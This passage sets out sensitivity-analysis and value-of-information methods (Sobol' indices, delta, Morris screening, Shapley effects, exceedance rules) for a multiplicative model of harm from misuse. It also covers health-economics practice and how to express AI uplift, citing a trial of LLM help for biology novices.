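For a product of independent factors, both indices have exact formulas. Let μᵢ be the mean of factor Xᵢ, and let vᵢ be its squared coefficient of variation, which is its variance divided by its squared mean. The average of Xᵢ² is then μᵢ²(1 + vᵢ). Under independence, the average square of the product is the product of the average squares. If M is the mean of H, subtracting M² gives the variance:

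Var(H) = M² × (∏(1 + vⱼ) − 1)

where ∏ means the product over all the factors. If Xᵢ alone became known, the expected value of H would be Xᵢ × M/μᵢ, which has variance vᵢM². Dividing by Var(H) gives

Sᵢ = vᵢ / (∏(1 + vⱼ) − 1)

If every factor except Xᵢ became known, H would be Xᵢ multiplied by a known number. Its variance would be vᵢμᵢ² times the square of that number. Averaging the square over the other factors contributes μⱼ²(1 + vⱼ) for each of them, so

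Tᵢ = vᵢ × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ(1 + vⱼ) / (∏(1 + vⱼ) − 1)

For a lognormal factor, v is exp(σ²) − 1. Each factor in the running example has a log standard deviation of 0.978, so v is 1.60 and the product of the four (1 + v) terms is 46.0. Each factor therefore has a first-order index of 1.60/45.0 = 0.036 and a total-effect index of 0.63.

The four first-order indices add up to 14%. Interactions account for the other 86% of the variance: 34% from pairs of factors, 37% from groups of three and 15% from all four together. Each factor's first-order index shrinks quickly as more factors are multiplied. For lognormal factors that each have a log standard deviation of 1, it is 27% with two factors and about 1% with five (Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola, 2012, *Moment Independent Importance Measures*).

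On the log scale, the interactions disappear, so each factor's first-order and total-effect indices both equal its share of the log variance, which is 25% in the running example.

### What the numbers answer

Learning one factor exactly would narrow the 90% interval for H from a factor of 25 either way to a factor of 16, so research on a single factor could be useful even though its first-order index is only 0.036.

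The index is so low because it averages very different results. The variance that remains after learning one factor is proportional to the square of that factor's value. Learning that damage per success is $50 million, its median, reduces the variance of H by 86%, but learning that it is above about $133 million, which has a 16% chance, increases the variance. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, in *Interactions and computer experiments*, prove that learning an input can increase the variance only if the model has interactions. They use this to explain why fixing some inputs in a model of human heart cells made the output more uncertain.

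The total-effect index is also an average, and it is high because of the few cases in which the other three factors are all large. Learning those three factors would leave 63% of the variance on average, but less than 0.2% in half of all cases.

Now suppose the experts know damage only to within a factor of 20 either way, while the other three intervals stay the same.

| Measure | Damage per success | Each other factor |
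|---|---|---|
| First-order index, in dollars | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Total-effect index, in dollars | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Share of log variance | 54% | 15% |

The figure of 0.05 means that learning the value of damage alone would be expected to reduce dollar variance by 5%. The figure of 0.97 means that 97% of the variance would be expected to remain if every factor except damage were known. It does not mean that damage causes 97% of the variance, since each of the other factors has an index of 0.62 and the four indices add up to far more than 1. The log share of 54% describes proportional uncertainty. The 90% interval for H runs from 1/60 of its median to 60 times its median. Learning the value of damage would reduce the factor of 60 to 16, while learning one of the other factors would reduce it only to 43.

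All three figures are correct, but none is the single right measure of importance. An analyst deciding whether to drop a factor from further study should use its total-effect index, and one trying to narrow the range should use the log shares. A narrower range may not change a decision.

All three measures also rank damage first. They always rank independent lognormal factors in the same order, because each measure rises with a factor's log standard deviation. A tornado chart gives that order too, so an analyst who only wants to rank such factors doesn't need Sobol' indices.

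### Dollars or logarithms

The choice of scale can reverse the ranking when the factors have differently shaped distributions. Suppose a product includes a lognormal factor from the running example, a "spread" factor and a "defence" factor. The spread factor has a 0.1% chance of being 1,000 times its usual value, perhaps because attacks might spread far beyond their targets. The defence factor has a 10% chance of being a thousandth of its usual value, perhaps because a new defence might work almost perfectly.

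| Factor | Squared coefficient of variation | Log variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, within a factor of 5 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| Spread | 250 | 0.05 |
| Defence | 0.11 | 4.3 |

The spread factor ranks first and the defence factor last when harm is measured in dollars, but the order reverses when harm is measured in logarithms. The small chance of wide spread doubles expected harm but barely changes most percentiles, while the defence factor adds a large group of very low values and lowers expected harm by only 10%. An analyst concerned with expected harm would choose the dollar ranking here.

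Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, found problems with both the raw and logarithmic scales in models of underground stores for radioactive waste. One model estimated the yearly radiation dose to a person near a store for high-level waste. The 25 runs with the highest peak doses, out of 3,000, accounted for half the variance, so a few extreme runs could determine the ranking of inputs. The logarithmic scale excluded most runs, because only 491 released any radiation and zero has no logarithm. It also gives a thousandfold change in a trivial dose the same weight as a thousandfold change in a dangerous one.

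Becker compromised by transforming each dose y to log₂(1 + y/a), where a is a threshold between low and high doses. This curve is almost straight well below the threshold and close to logarithmic well above it. Becker also tried raising y/a to a small power. The choice of scale changed the results. For doses around 500,000 years from now, the volume of brine trapped in the salt had a first-order index below 0.04 on the original scale and between 0.32 and 0.44 on the transformed scales. In a second model, for less radioactive waste, the top-ranked input changed from the closure rate of the sealed waste area to the initial permeability of its seal.

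Becker set the threshold about three orders of magnitude below the highest doses, and a different threshold could give different indices. In a misuse model, the analyst could instead set the threshold at the lowest level of harm that would concern a regulator. Choosing that level is a value judgement, as is choosing whether to work in dollars or logarithms.

Even an analyst who ranks the factors in dollars should also run the calculation in logarithms as a check. With independent inputs, the first-order indices of a pure product add up to 1 on the log scale, so a sum clearly below 1 means the model does more than multiply. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti call an interaction "removable" if some order-preserving transformation of the output turns the model into a sum. They prove that no such transformation exists for models with more than two inputs that switch between different formulas. The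 interaction would therefore remain in a model where attacks succeed far more often once defenders are overloaded. But the check can miss small effects. In one of their examples, the first-order indices add up to 0.999 although the model is not a sum.

### Comparing whole distributions

Another way to avoid choosing a scale is to measure how far the entire distribution moves. Borgonovo's delta compares the output's density curve before and after an input becomes known. Half the area between the two curves is the largest change that learning the input's value makes to the probability of any output event. Delta is the average of this half-area over the input's possible values.

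Borgonovo and colleagues found that delta is 0.185 for each factor in a product of four equally uncertain lognormals. Learning one factor in the running example would therefore change the probability of some event by 18.5 percentage points on average. The result is the same in dollars and in logarithms, because changing the scale doesn't change the probability of any event. If damage is known only to within a factor of 20, its delta rises to 0.33 and the delta of each other factor falls to 0.14.

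Delta can also detect effects that the first-order index misses. In the Ishigami function, a standard test model, one input has a first-order index of zero because learning its value never changes the expected output. Learning it does change the shape of the output's distribution, so its delta is above zero.

A drawback of ignoring scale is that delta gives the same weight to moving 10% of the probability from $1,000 to $10,000 as to moving it from $1 billion to $10 billion. The deltas of separate inputs also don't add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of a total. They are harder to estimate than a variance because the analyst has to compare density curves, though Borgonovo and colleagues note that the same Monte Carlo sample can provide both. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) studies estimators for a related measure, the Cramér–von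 Mises index, which uses cumulative probabilities instead of densities.

If an analyst transforms the output, delta is one of the few measures whose results still apply directly to the original scale. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014) found in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* that transformations can make estimates converge when they otherwise would not, but that measures that change with the scale may then give misleading results.

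### Screening with elementary effects

When a model has dozens of inputs or runs slowly, the analyst may first want to find the inputs that can safely be ignored. Max Morris proposed a method for this in 1991. The analyst starts from a random point and changes one input at a time in a random order, keeping each change before making the next. The change in output divided by the size of the input step is called an elementary effect. A path through k inputs takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input. The analyst repeats this from other starting points, usually 10 to 50 times.

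The average of an input's effects measures its overall influence, and their standard deviation shows whether that influence depends on the other inputs or on the input's own level. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the average, so Campolongo and colleagues recommend averaging the absolute values. They also choose paths that lie far apart, to cover the range of inputs better with the same number of runs.

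If each factor in the running example can take only its median or its 95th percentile, raising one factor adds $40 million when the other three are at their medians. That increase is multiplied by five for each other factor that is at its 95th percentile. The average effect is $1.08 billion, and the standard deviation is $1.53 billion. A standard deviation this large is a clear sign of interaction, and it falls to zero when the effects are measured on the logarithm of the estimate. If damage is known only to within a factor of 20, its average effect is $5.1 billion, compared with $3.8 billion for each of the other factors.

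With 100 inputs, ten paths take 1,010 runs, while Sobol' indices with samples of only 1,000 take 102,000. The path method is somewhat less precise. Campolongo and colleagues tested it on three groups of inputs with total-effect indices of 0.436, 0.429 and 0.393. With ten paths, their measure correctly gave the three groups similar importance, but it ranked the 0.429 group last. The results also depend on the levels the analyst chooses, especially for a lognormal factor, which has no highest value. None of this matters for a four-factor product with exact formulas, but it may matter for a detailed attack model with many steps.

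### When the inputs are dependent

Swapping values between two samples works only if the inputs are independent. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) points out that when inputs are dependent, the mixed values no longer follow their joint distribution. In the earlier example of attackers who choose between banks and clinics, mixing two draws could give 40 attempts a year, twice the possible total.

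Better estimators can avoid this error, but the indices are still no longer shares of the variance. In the running example with a log correlation of 0.3 between every pair of factors, each factor's first-order index for ln H is 47.5%, so the four add up to 190%. Each total-effect index is only 11%, although with independent inputs it could never be below the first-order index. Learning one factor now reveals more about ln H because it also tells the analyst something about the other three. For the same reason, knowing the other three leaves less uncertainty about that factor. Each index is still a correct measure of what it defines, but analysts can't add the indices up as shares or subtract one from the other to measure interaction.

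Some extensions split each contribution into a part due to the model and a part due to correlation. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti apply this to the sum 2X₁ + 3X₂, where each input has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.7. The variance of the sum is 21.4, and the decomposition assigns −14.77 of it to an interaction between the inputs. They call this interaction "spurious" because a sum has none. Owen and Prieur (2016) object in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that such schemes can give an input negative importance, which ranks it below an input that the model never uses. They also note that the decomposition requires conditions that even correlated normal inputs fail to meet.

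Owen and Prieur prefer the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Owen had proposed using it for independent inputs in 2014. If the analyst learns the inputs one at a time, each input gets credit for how much it increases the explained variance, Var(E(Y given the inputs known so far)). An input's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders, divided by the total variance. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1.

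Two inputs can be learned in only two orders. In the correlated sum, learning X₁ first explains 16.81 of the total variance of 21.4. Learning X₂ first explains 19.36, which leaves 2.04 for X₁. The Shapley effect of X₁ is the average of its two contributions, 16.81 and 2.04, as a share of the total variance. This comes to 44%, and X₂ gets the other 56%.

With independent inputs, the method divides the variance from each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so a Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total-effect indices. When damage is known only to within a factor of 20, its Shapley effect in dollars is 38%, and each of the other factors has 21%. These shares are much closer together than the log shares of 54% and 15%, because most of the dollar variance comes from interactions and is divided equally. The equal division is a fairness convention and doesn't show how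 the factors cause harm.

Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended the argument for Shapley effects to dependent inputs, where the shares still sum to the total variance. In the running example with correlations of 0.3, each factor gets 25% of the log variance, but readers cannot tell from this figure alone that the factors are correlated. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) notes that Shapley effects combine the contributions of interaction and dependence instead of separating them. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, proposed an additional index because Shapley effects for single inputs give no information about interactions.

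An input can also get credit without affecting the output. If a model's output equals X₁, and X₂ has a correlation of 0.7 with X₁, then X₂ gets a Shapley effect of 24.5% when both are normal. This is reasonable for deciding what to measure, since X₂ provides evidence about X₁, but misleading for deciding what to control, because changing X₂ would not change the output. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of credit as a limitation that has led others to develop new indices.

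Computation is also an obstacle, because the number of possible groups grows from 15 with four inputs to more than a million with 20. The 2020 algorithm avoids going through every group by sampling random orders, and requires N × (k + 1) runs. When inputs are dependent, it must also draw some of them conditional on the values of others, which can be difficult. The coupled sampling method in the 2026 paper is intended to make those draws when no direct method exists.

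The analysis is simpler if the analyst can name the cause of the dependence. In the common-parent version of the running example, the shared threat level and the four factors' own errors are independent of each other, so the ordinary decomposition works again. With correlations of 0.3, the threat level accounts for 63% of the log variance, and each factor's own error accounts for 9%. These results suggest studying the general threat from criminals before any of the four factors. The Shapley effects could not show this because they were 25% for every factor.

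### Rare large losses

Variance gives great weight to extreme outcomes because it squares their distance from the mean. In the running example, about half the variance comes from cases where harm exceeds $21 billion a year. These cases have a probability of about one in 22,000, so most simulations with 10,000 draws contain none. An analyst would need about 450 million independent draws to estimate the variance with a standard error of 10%, which is another reason to use the exact formulas.

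This emphasis on the tail might suit someone worried about catastrophe, but a regulator whose limit is $100 million would be ranking inputs mainly by their effect on losses more than 200 times that size. If no attack could plausibly do so much damage, the dollar indices depend on a part of the distribution that the analyst should have cut off. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* says that Sobol' indices are less suitable when the concern is a median, a tail or a quantile. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola cite a theorem by Cox showing that someone who judges gambles only by their mean and variance can refuse a higher chance of winning a fixed prize.

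When a regulator has a limit on harm, the analyst can measure how much each input influences whether harm exceeds it. The analyst replaces H with a variable that equals 1 if harm exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, then calculates the same indices for that variable. Monteiro and colleagues call this target sensitivity analysis and distinguish it from conditional analysis, which measures what influences the output once it is past the limit.

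In the running example with a limit of $100 million, each factor has a first-order index of 0.11 and a total-effect index of 0.53 for crossing the limit. If damage is known only to within a factor of 20, its first-order index rises to 0.31 and that of each other factor falls to 0.08. The 0.31 is a much more useful indicator of damage's importance than its first-order index for dollar variance, which is 0.05.

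An ordinary simulation can also show roughly which inputs matter, without any sensitivity indices. The analyst selects the draws above the limit and compares their inputs with those of the full sample. In the version with very uncertain damage, the geometric mean of damage per success rises from $50 million in all draws to about $350 million in those above the limit. The geometric mean of the number of actors rises only from 10 to 18.

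This works well if enough draws exceed the limit. According to Monteiro and colleagues, estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million ordinary draws. Methods such as importance sampling can produce more of the rare cases. Their new method then estimates Shapley effects for crossing the limit from a single sample of those cases, even with more than ten correlated inputs. It also provides error bounds without running the model again. This makes it practical for slow models, where earlier methods needed too many runs or could handle only a few inputs. For a regulator who sets a percentile instead of a dollar limit, *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) develops comparable measures.

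The ranking still depends on the limit. The spread factor has a 0.1% chance of multiplying harm by 1,000. Adding it to the running example raises the chance of exceeding $100 million only from 12.0% to 12.1%, but more than triples the chance of exceeding $10 billion, from about one in 4,800 to one in 1,400.

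## Which uncertainties could change a decision

An input can account for most of the variance in an estimate without affecting any choice. Suppose a regulator must choose between two safeguards that cost the same. One would prevent 60% of successful attacks and the other 40%. The first is better whether a successful attack does $10 million or $10 billion in damage, so research on damage cannot change the choice, even if damage is by far the most uncertain factor. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) notes that there are many such cases. If the better safeguard cost more, the choice could depend on the damage.

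The value of information measures how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. It is expressed in money, or whatever unit the decision-maker cares about, so a funder can compare it directly with the cost of the research.

### Definitions

Let L(a, X) be the total cost, including any harm, if the decision-maker takes action a and the inputs have the values X. Without further information, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost. With perfect information, the decision-maker learns X first and then chooses. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference:

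EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, X)] − E[minₐ L(a, X)]

The first term is the lowest average loss achievable with one action for all values of X, and the second is the average loss when the best action is chosen for each value of X.

For perfect information about a single input Xᵢ, the formula is

EVPPIᵢ = minₐ E[L(a, X)] − E[minₐ E(L(a, X) given Xᵢ)]

where the extra P stands for "partial". *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains why the last term has two averages. The inner one covers the inputs that are still uncertain after the decision-maker learns Xᵢ. The outer one covers the possible values of Xᵢ, because nobody knows in advance what the research will find.

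*Value of Information* (2017) credits the EVPI to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and notes that it is an upper bound on the expected gain from any new information. A study that costs more than the EVPI is therefore not worth doing for that decision alone.

### A safeguard for the running example

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and removes all the harm in the running example. Mean harm is about $68 million a year, so a decision-maker who minimises expected cost declines the safeguard. Someone who knew the true value of H would buy it only if H were above $100 million, and would then save H minus $100 million. The EVPI is the average of that saving, counting it as zero when H is below $100 million.

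Let M be mean harm, C the cost of the safeguard, and s the log standard deviation of the factors that the decision-maker will learn, taken together. If the factors are independent and lognormal, and M is below C, then

value = M × Φ(d) − C × Φ(d − s), where d = ln(M/C)/s + s/2

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x. The first term is the expected harm that the safeguard would prevent, and the second is the expected spending on it. Learning all four factors means s = 1.96, which gives 68 × 0.782 − 100 × 0.120, or about $41 million a year. Learning one factor means s = 0.978, which gives about $18 million.

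| Factors learned | Value per year | Chance that the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| One | $18 million | 19% |
| Two | $28 million | 17% |
| Three | $36 million | 14% |
| All four | $41 million | 12% |

The chance of changing the decision falls as the value of the information rises. Someone who learns only one factor has to use averages for the other three, and will sometimes buy an unnecessary safeguard. Better information leads to fewer purchases, but those purchases prevent more harm.

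The four single values add up to $71 million, more than the joint value of $41 million, because the sum counts some savings more than once. Most of the savings come from cases in which several factors are high together. For example, if all four are at their 95th percentiles, harm is $6.25 billion. Learning any one of them would be enough to make the decision-maker buy the safeguard, so the sum counts that avoided loss four times.

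Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that the opposite can also happen. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, learning one factor would be worth only $0.2 million, but learning all four would be worth $14 million. A single factor would have to be 24 times its median to justify buying the safeguard, whereas several moderately high factors could justify it together. A funder who considered each study separately might reject all four, even if the full set was worth paying for.

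If the safeguard cost $10 million, the decision-maker would buy it, and learning one factor would again be worth about $0.2 million. The distribution of harm and each factor's share of the variance are the same at all three prices. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists how uncertain the decision is as one influence on an input's information value, along with the input's spread and its effect on the outcome.

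Straub and colleagues also identify a decision for which an input's first-order index equals its information value as a share of the EVPI. In that decision, the decision-maker has to name a number for the output and incurs a penalty proportional to the squared error. Each factor in the running example has a first-order index of 0.036, but its information value is 43% of the EVPI for the decision about the $100 million safeguard.

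### Information about a rejected option

The most valuable information can be about an option the decision-maker does not currently prefer. Straub and colleagues give an example with three protection systems, where a load above a system's capacity causes damage.

| System | Price | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €13 million | €5.31 million | €18.31 million |
| 2 | €15 million | €0.84 million | €15.84 million |
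| 3 | €17 million | €0.12 million | €17.12 million |

System 2 is the best choice on present knowledge. Yet learning the exact capacity of system 1 is worth €459,000, more than learning any other input that research could settle, because system 1 might be strong enough for its lower price to make it the better choice. Learning the capacity of system 3 is worth nothing, because even if it never failed, its price alone would exceed the expected total cost of system 2.

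Knowing the largest future load would be worth €1.88 million, but that load varies by chance, and no study can remove that variation. Straub and colleagues therefore compare the value of knowing each input with €0.92 million, the value of knowing everything except chance outcomes. In the running example, perfect information means knowing the long-run average H, not when the next attack will come.

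Real studies also leave some doubt about what they measure. Suppose a study of one factor has an error as large as the experts', fivefold in either direction. The study would halve the factor's log variance and be worth about $10 million a year, compared with $18 million for learning the factor exactly.

When there is no formula, an analyst can estimate these values from an existing Monte Carlo simulation. Straub and colleagues fit a smooth curve of each option's result against the input of interest, and use the curves to pick the best option in each draw. They then average how much better that option did than the original choice. This requires no further model runs if the existing simulation included every option.

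### What the one-at-a-time check misses

The table above gives a 19% chance that learning the true value of one factor would change the decision about the $100 million safeguard. A one-at-a-time analysis suggests instead that no factor could change it, because every bar in the tornado chart ends at $50 million.

The error comes from holding the other factors at their medians. If the factors are independent, expected harm given one factor's value is that value multiplied by the means of the others. With the others at their means, setting one factor to its 95th percentile brings expected harm to $210 million, and the decision changes when the factor reaches only 2.4 times its median, which is 24 actors or $119 million in damage per success. An analyst who has only a spreadsheet can fix the check by holding the other factors at their means instead of their medians.

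Using means is not enough when the factors are correlated. With a log correlation of 0.3 between every pair, mean harm rises to $380 million, and the decision-maker should buy the safeguard. Someone who assumed independence and declined it would face an expected cost $280 million a year higher than necessary. The decision reverses at a correlation of only about 0.07. In this example, whether the errors are related matters more than the exact value of any one factor.

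Learning the value of a single factor is now worth about $39 million a year, because it also provides evidence about the other factors. The saving comes from cases where harm turns out to be low and the safeguard unnecessary.

### Limiting the chance of a large loss

A regulator using an exceedance rule, such as the earlier 5% limit on the chance of harm above $100 million, would require the safeguard even if the factors are independent, whereas the expected-cost rule would not justify it in that case.

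The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. If there is a 1% chance that annual harm is $20 billion and a 99% chance that it is zero, expected harm is $200 million. The expected-cost rule favours the safeguard, but the exceedance rule does not require it. The exceedance rule does not account for how far harm exceeds the limit or what the safeguard costs.

The exceedance rule has the advantage of depending less than the expected-cost rule on the extreme tail, which analysts know least about. Log correlations of 0.3 reverse the choice under the expected-cost rule, but the exceedance rule requires the safeguard with or without them.

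A decision-maker who follows an exceedance rule can be worse off with free information. Suppose there is a 4% chance that annual harm is $200 million and otherwise it is zero. The rule does not require the safeguard, and expected harm is $8 million. A free test then shows that 60% of situations are certainly harmless and the other 40% have a 10% chance of the harm. The rule now requires the safeguard in that 40%, so expected cost rises to $40 million. Under the expected-cost rule, free information cannot raise the expected cost, because the decision-maker can ignore it.

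A strict limit makes more sense if crossing it has a consequence of its own, such as bankruptcy. The decision-maker could then add the cost of that consequence to L and keep the expected-cost rule.

### From one-way to probabilistic analysis in health economics

Health economists have faced these problems for decades, because public health systems must decide on limited evidence which treatments to fund. They usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. They call one-at-a-time analysis "one-way" or "deterministic" sensitivity analysis, and a Monte Carlo simulation that varies all the inputs "probabilistic sensitivity analysis".

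The results were hard to present at first. Each draw gives two numbers, the extra cost of a treatment and its extra benefit, and a scatter plot of many such pairs is difficult to read. OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* describes how, in the 1990s, van Hout converted the pairs into a curve showing the proportion of draws in which the treatment would be acceptable at each price per unit of health.

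England's assessment body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), has required manufacturers to submit probabilistic analyses since 2004. But a 2013 consensus report, *Economic analyses to support decisions about HPV vaccination*, found that only a few groups modelling the vaccine had used the method, even in developed countries. It suggested that their models had many inputs whose distributions were hard to specify, and that dependence between the inputs made the computing demanding.

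NICE's manual, updated in 2026, says that its committees should base their preferred estimate on a probabilistic analysis where possible, unless the model is linear. Manufacturers must justify their distributions, consider evidence on correlations and state their assumptions about them. They must also report the probability that full knowledge would lead to a different decision. In the independent version of the running example, that probability is 12% for the safeguard.

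NICE considers one-way analyses and tornado charts useful for finding influential inputs, but warns that they become less helpful for showing combined uncertainty as the number of inputs grows. It also allows analysts to report a "switching value", the value at which an input would change the decision, except for inputs that are highly correlated with other influential ones. The running example supports that exception and shows that a switching value can mislead even for independent inputs if the baseline is wrong.

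In Canada, CADTH's 2017 *Guidelines for the Economic Evaluation of Health Technologies* recommend a value-of-information analysis when a decision-maker is interested in collecting more data. According to ISPOR's *Pharmacoeconomic Guidelines*, a summary of national rules, analysts in Canada should run scenario analyses probabilistically too. In its section on uncertainty, NICE asks for the probability of a wrong decision but not the expected loss from one, so its committees may not learn whether the error would be serious.

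### Criticisms of the practice

Committees can misuse the probabilities by choosing the option most likely to be cost-effective, which Bilcke and Beutels's *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty* lists as a persistent error. With log correlations of 0.3, there is an 80% chance that harm is below $100 million, in which case declining the safeguard is cheaper. Buying it is still better on average because the other 20% of cases are so costly.

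*Stochastic cost-effectiveness analysis on population benefits* describes a related weakness of the acceptability curve, citing work by Sendi and colleagues. If every draw had ten times the extra cost and ten times the extra benefit, each would still fall on the same side of the limit. The curve would therefore stay the same, even though the loss from a wrong decision would be ten times as large.

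It is hard to tell how much a treatment's probability of being cost-effective influences real decisions. Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013, *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*) compared these probabilities with the outcomes of 31 NICE assessments, and suggested that NICE tended to recommend treatments with at least a 40% chance of being cost-effective. When the probability is taken at the lowest price limit in each assessment, NICE approved 17 of the 21 treatments above that level and 2 of the 10 below it. But the limits ranged from £15,000 to £70,000 per QALY, and the committees may have been responding to the estimated cost per QALY alone, since a treatment with a low estimate will usually have a high probability too. About two-thirds of the assessments that the search found gave no probability, and Adalsteinsson and Toumi found no comments on how the simulated results were distributed.

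Some modellers decline to run a probabilistic analysis because they think it would mislead. *Prediction of Relapse Using Digital Technology in People in Recovery*, an early evaluation of an app for people recovering from addiction, argues that such an analysis can make results look more accurate than they are when key clinical data are missing. The evaluation instead varies each input by 20% either way. That range is no better supported by data than a probability distribution would be, and it may look more precise. The evaluation's threshold analysis is easier to defend because it calculates an acceptable price for a given level of effectiveness, without assuming how effective the app is.

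*Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes* dropped a planned probabilistic analysis because the analysis could not fully capture uncertainty about the model's structure. A simulation that omits this uncertainty gives too narrow a range, but so does a one-way analysis of the same model. NICE's approach is to run separate scenarios for different structures, or to give each structure a probability and include those probabilities in the simulation.

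Missing correlations are a harder problem. *Association between a regional reimbursement policy and treatment escalation*, a 2026 study of treatments for high blood pressure in the lungs, took the effects of several drugs from one combined analysis of trials, so the errors in those estimates were probably correlated. The correlations were unavailable, and sampling the effects independently could have misrepresented the uncertainty. The modellers therefore varied the combined effect by 25% either way. This avoids treating the errors as independent, but the 25% is still an assumption about how far they cancel. Repeating the simulation with several plausible correlations would have shown whether that assumption could change the conclusion.

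## Uplift from AI as a change in several factors

Access to an AI system could change any factor in a misuse model. More people might attempt an attack, each person might try more often, a larger share of attempts might succeed, and each success might do more damage. If H₀ is annual harm without the system and H₁ is annual harm with it, an analyst can report uplift as the ratio H₁/H₀ or as the difference H₁ − H₀.

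Suppose AI multiplies the four factors of the running example by u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄, and let U be the product of these multipliers. Then

H₁/H₀ = U

H₁ − H₀ = N × A × p × D × (U − 1)

The baseline factors cancel in the ratio but not in the difference. If AI changes only the chance of success, an analyst can calculate the ratio without knowing how much damage an attack does. The difference still depends on the damage and on the number of actors and attempts.

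The two measures therefore have different sensitivities. If each multiplier is known to be exactly 1.5, the ratio is 5.06, however uncertain the baseline is. The difference still has a median of $41 million a year, a 90% interval from $1.6 million to $1 billion, and a mean of about $275 million. All of that uncertainty comes from the baseline factors, so research on them could reduce it but would not change the ratio.

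A ratio is enough to show that one system helps attackers more than another. But a regulator comparing uplift with the cost of a safeguard needs the difference in risk, because a fivefold increase in a negligible risk may still be negligible.

The difference is also very sensitive to errors in U when the uplift is small. A 1% increase in U raises the difference by about U/(U − 1)%, which is 1.25% when U is 5.06 but 11% when U is 1.1.

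### Averaging a ratio

When both the baseline and the uplift are uncertain, the mean uplift ratio generally differs from the ratio of expected harm with AI to expected harm without it. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, baseline harm is $1 million and AI multiplies it by 10. In the other, baseline harm is $100 million and AI multiplies it by 1.1. The mean ratio is 5.55, but expected harm rises only from $50.5 million to $60 million, a ratio of 1.19. Multiplying the expected baseline by the mean ratio would give $280 million instead of $60 million.

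The covariance formula for a product accounts for the gap:

E(H₁)/E(H₀) = E(U) + Cov(U, H₀)/E(H₀)

The mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the means only if the uplift and the baseline are uncorrelated. A negative correlation is plausible, because attackers with a high baseline success rate often have less to gain from help. For expected harm, the ratio of the means is the right figure.

A simulation can also produce apparent uplift when there is none if it draws the versions with and without AI independently. In the running example, the average of the ratio H₁/H₀ then converges to 46 even when AI changes nothing. Low values of H₀ in the denominator produce very large ratios that low values of H₁ do not offset. Using the same baseline draws for both versions prevents this.

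### Several changes at once

In a one-at-a-time analysis, each of the four 1.5-fold increases raises median harm from $10 million to $15 million. Adding the four $5 million increases to the baseline gives $30 million, or three times the baseline. Raising all four factors together actually multiplies median harm by 1.5⁴ = 5.06, to $50.6 million. Interactions between pairs of factors account for $15 million of the difference, interactions among three for $5 million, and the interaction of all four for $0.6 million.

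Multiplying the separate ratios gives the correct answer here, but it can't work when a probability is close to 1. A step that succeeds with probability p can improve by a factor of at most 1/p, which is 1.25 for an 80% chance. One alternative is to multiply the odds. An 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 6 to 1, or 86%. For a 1% chance, the two methods give nearly the same result, 1.5% and 1.49%. Multiplying odds keeps probabilities below 1, but it is still an assumption about how AI helps.

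The chance of at least one successful attack in a year also cannot exceed 1. The medians of the running example imply 0.2 successes a year and an 18% chance of at least one. If the number of actors, the attempts and the success rate each rise by half, the expected number of successes rises by a factor of 3.4, to 0.675, but the chance of at least one rises by a factor of only 2.7, to 49%. A threshold for uplift must therefore specify whether it applies to the number of successful attacks or to the chance of at least one.

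### A trial with novices

Direct evidence about the multipliers is scarce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people with little laboratory experience. The trial assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks for five laboratory tasks, without human guidance, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each result.

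The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the language-model group completed it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

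The language-model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to the pooled results, an analysis they had not planned. For a "typical" task, it estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that the true multiplier is above 1.

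In the trial's planning figures, correlation between tasks reduces the expected uplift ratio. The team expected language models to raise the success rates on the three core tasks from 53% to 58%, from 58.5% to 85.5%, and from 42% to 63%. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2.4. But the team assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success on two of the tasks, and planned for completion of the sequence to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. Positive correlation raises both completion rates, but it raises the lower one proportionally more, which makes the ratio smaller.

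These expectations were far too high. Experts and forecasters surveyed separately predicted completion rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them. Their errors are a reason for caution about the misuse estimates below, which also rely on expert judgement.

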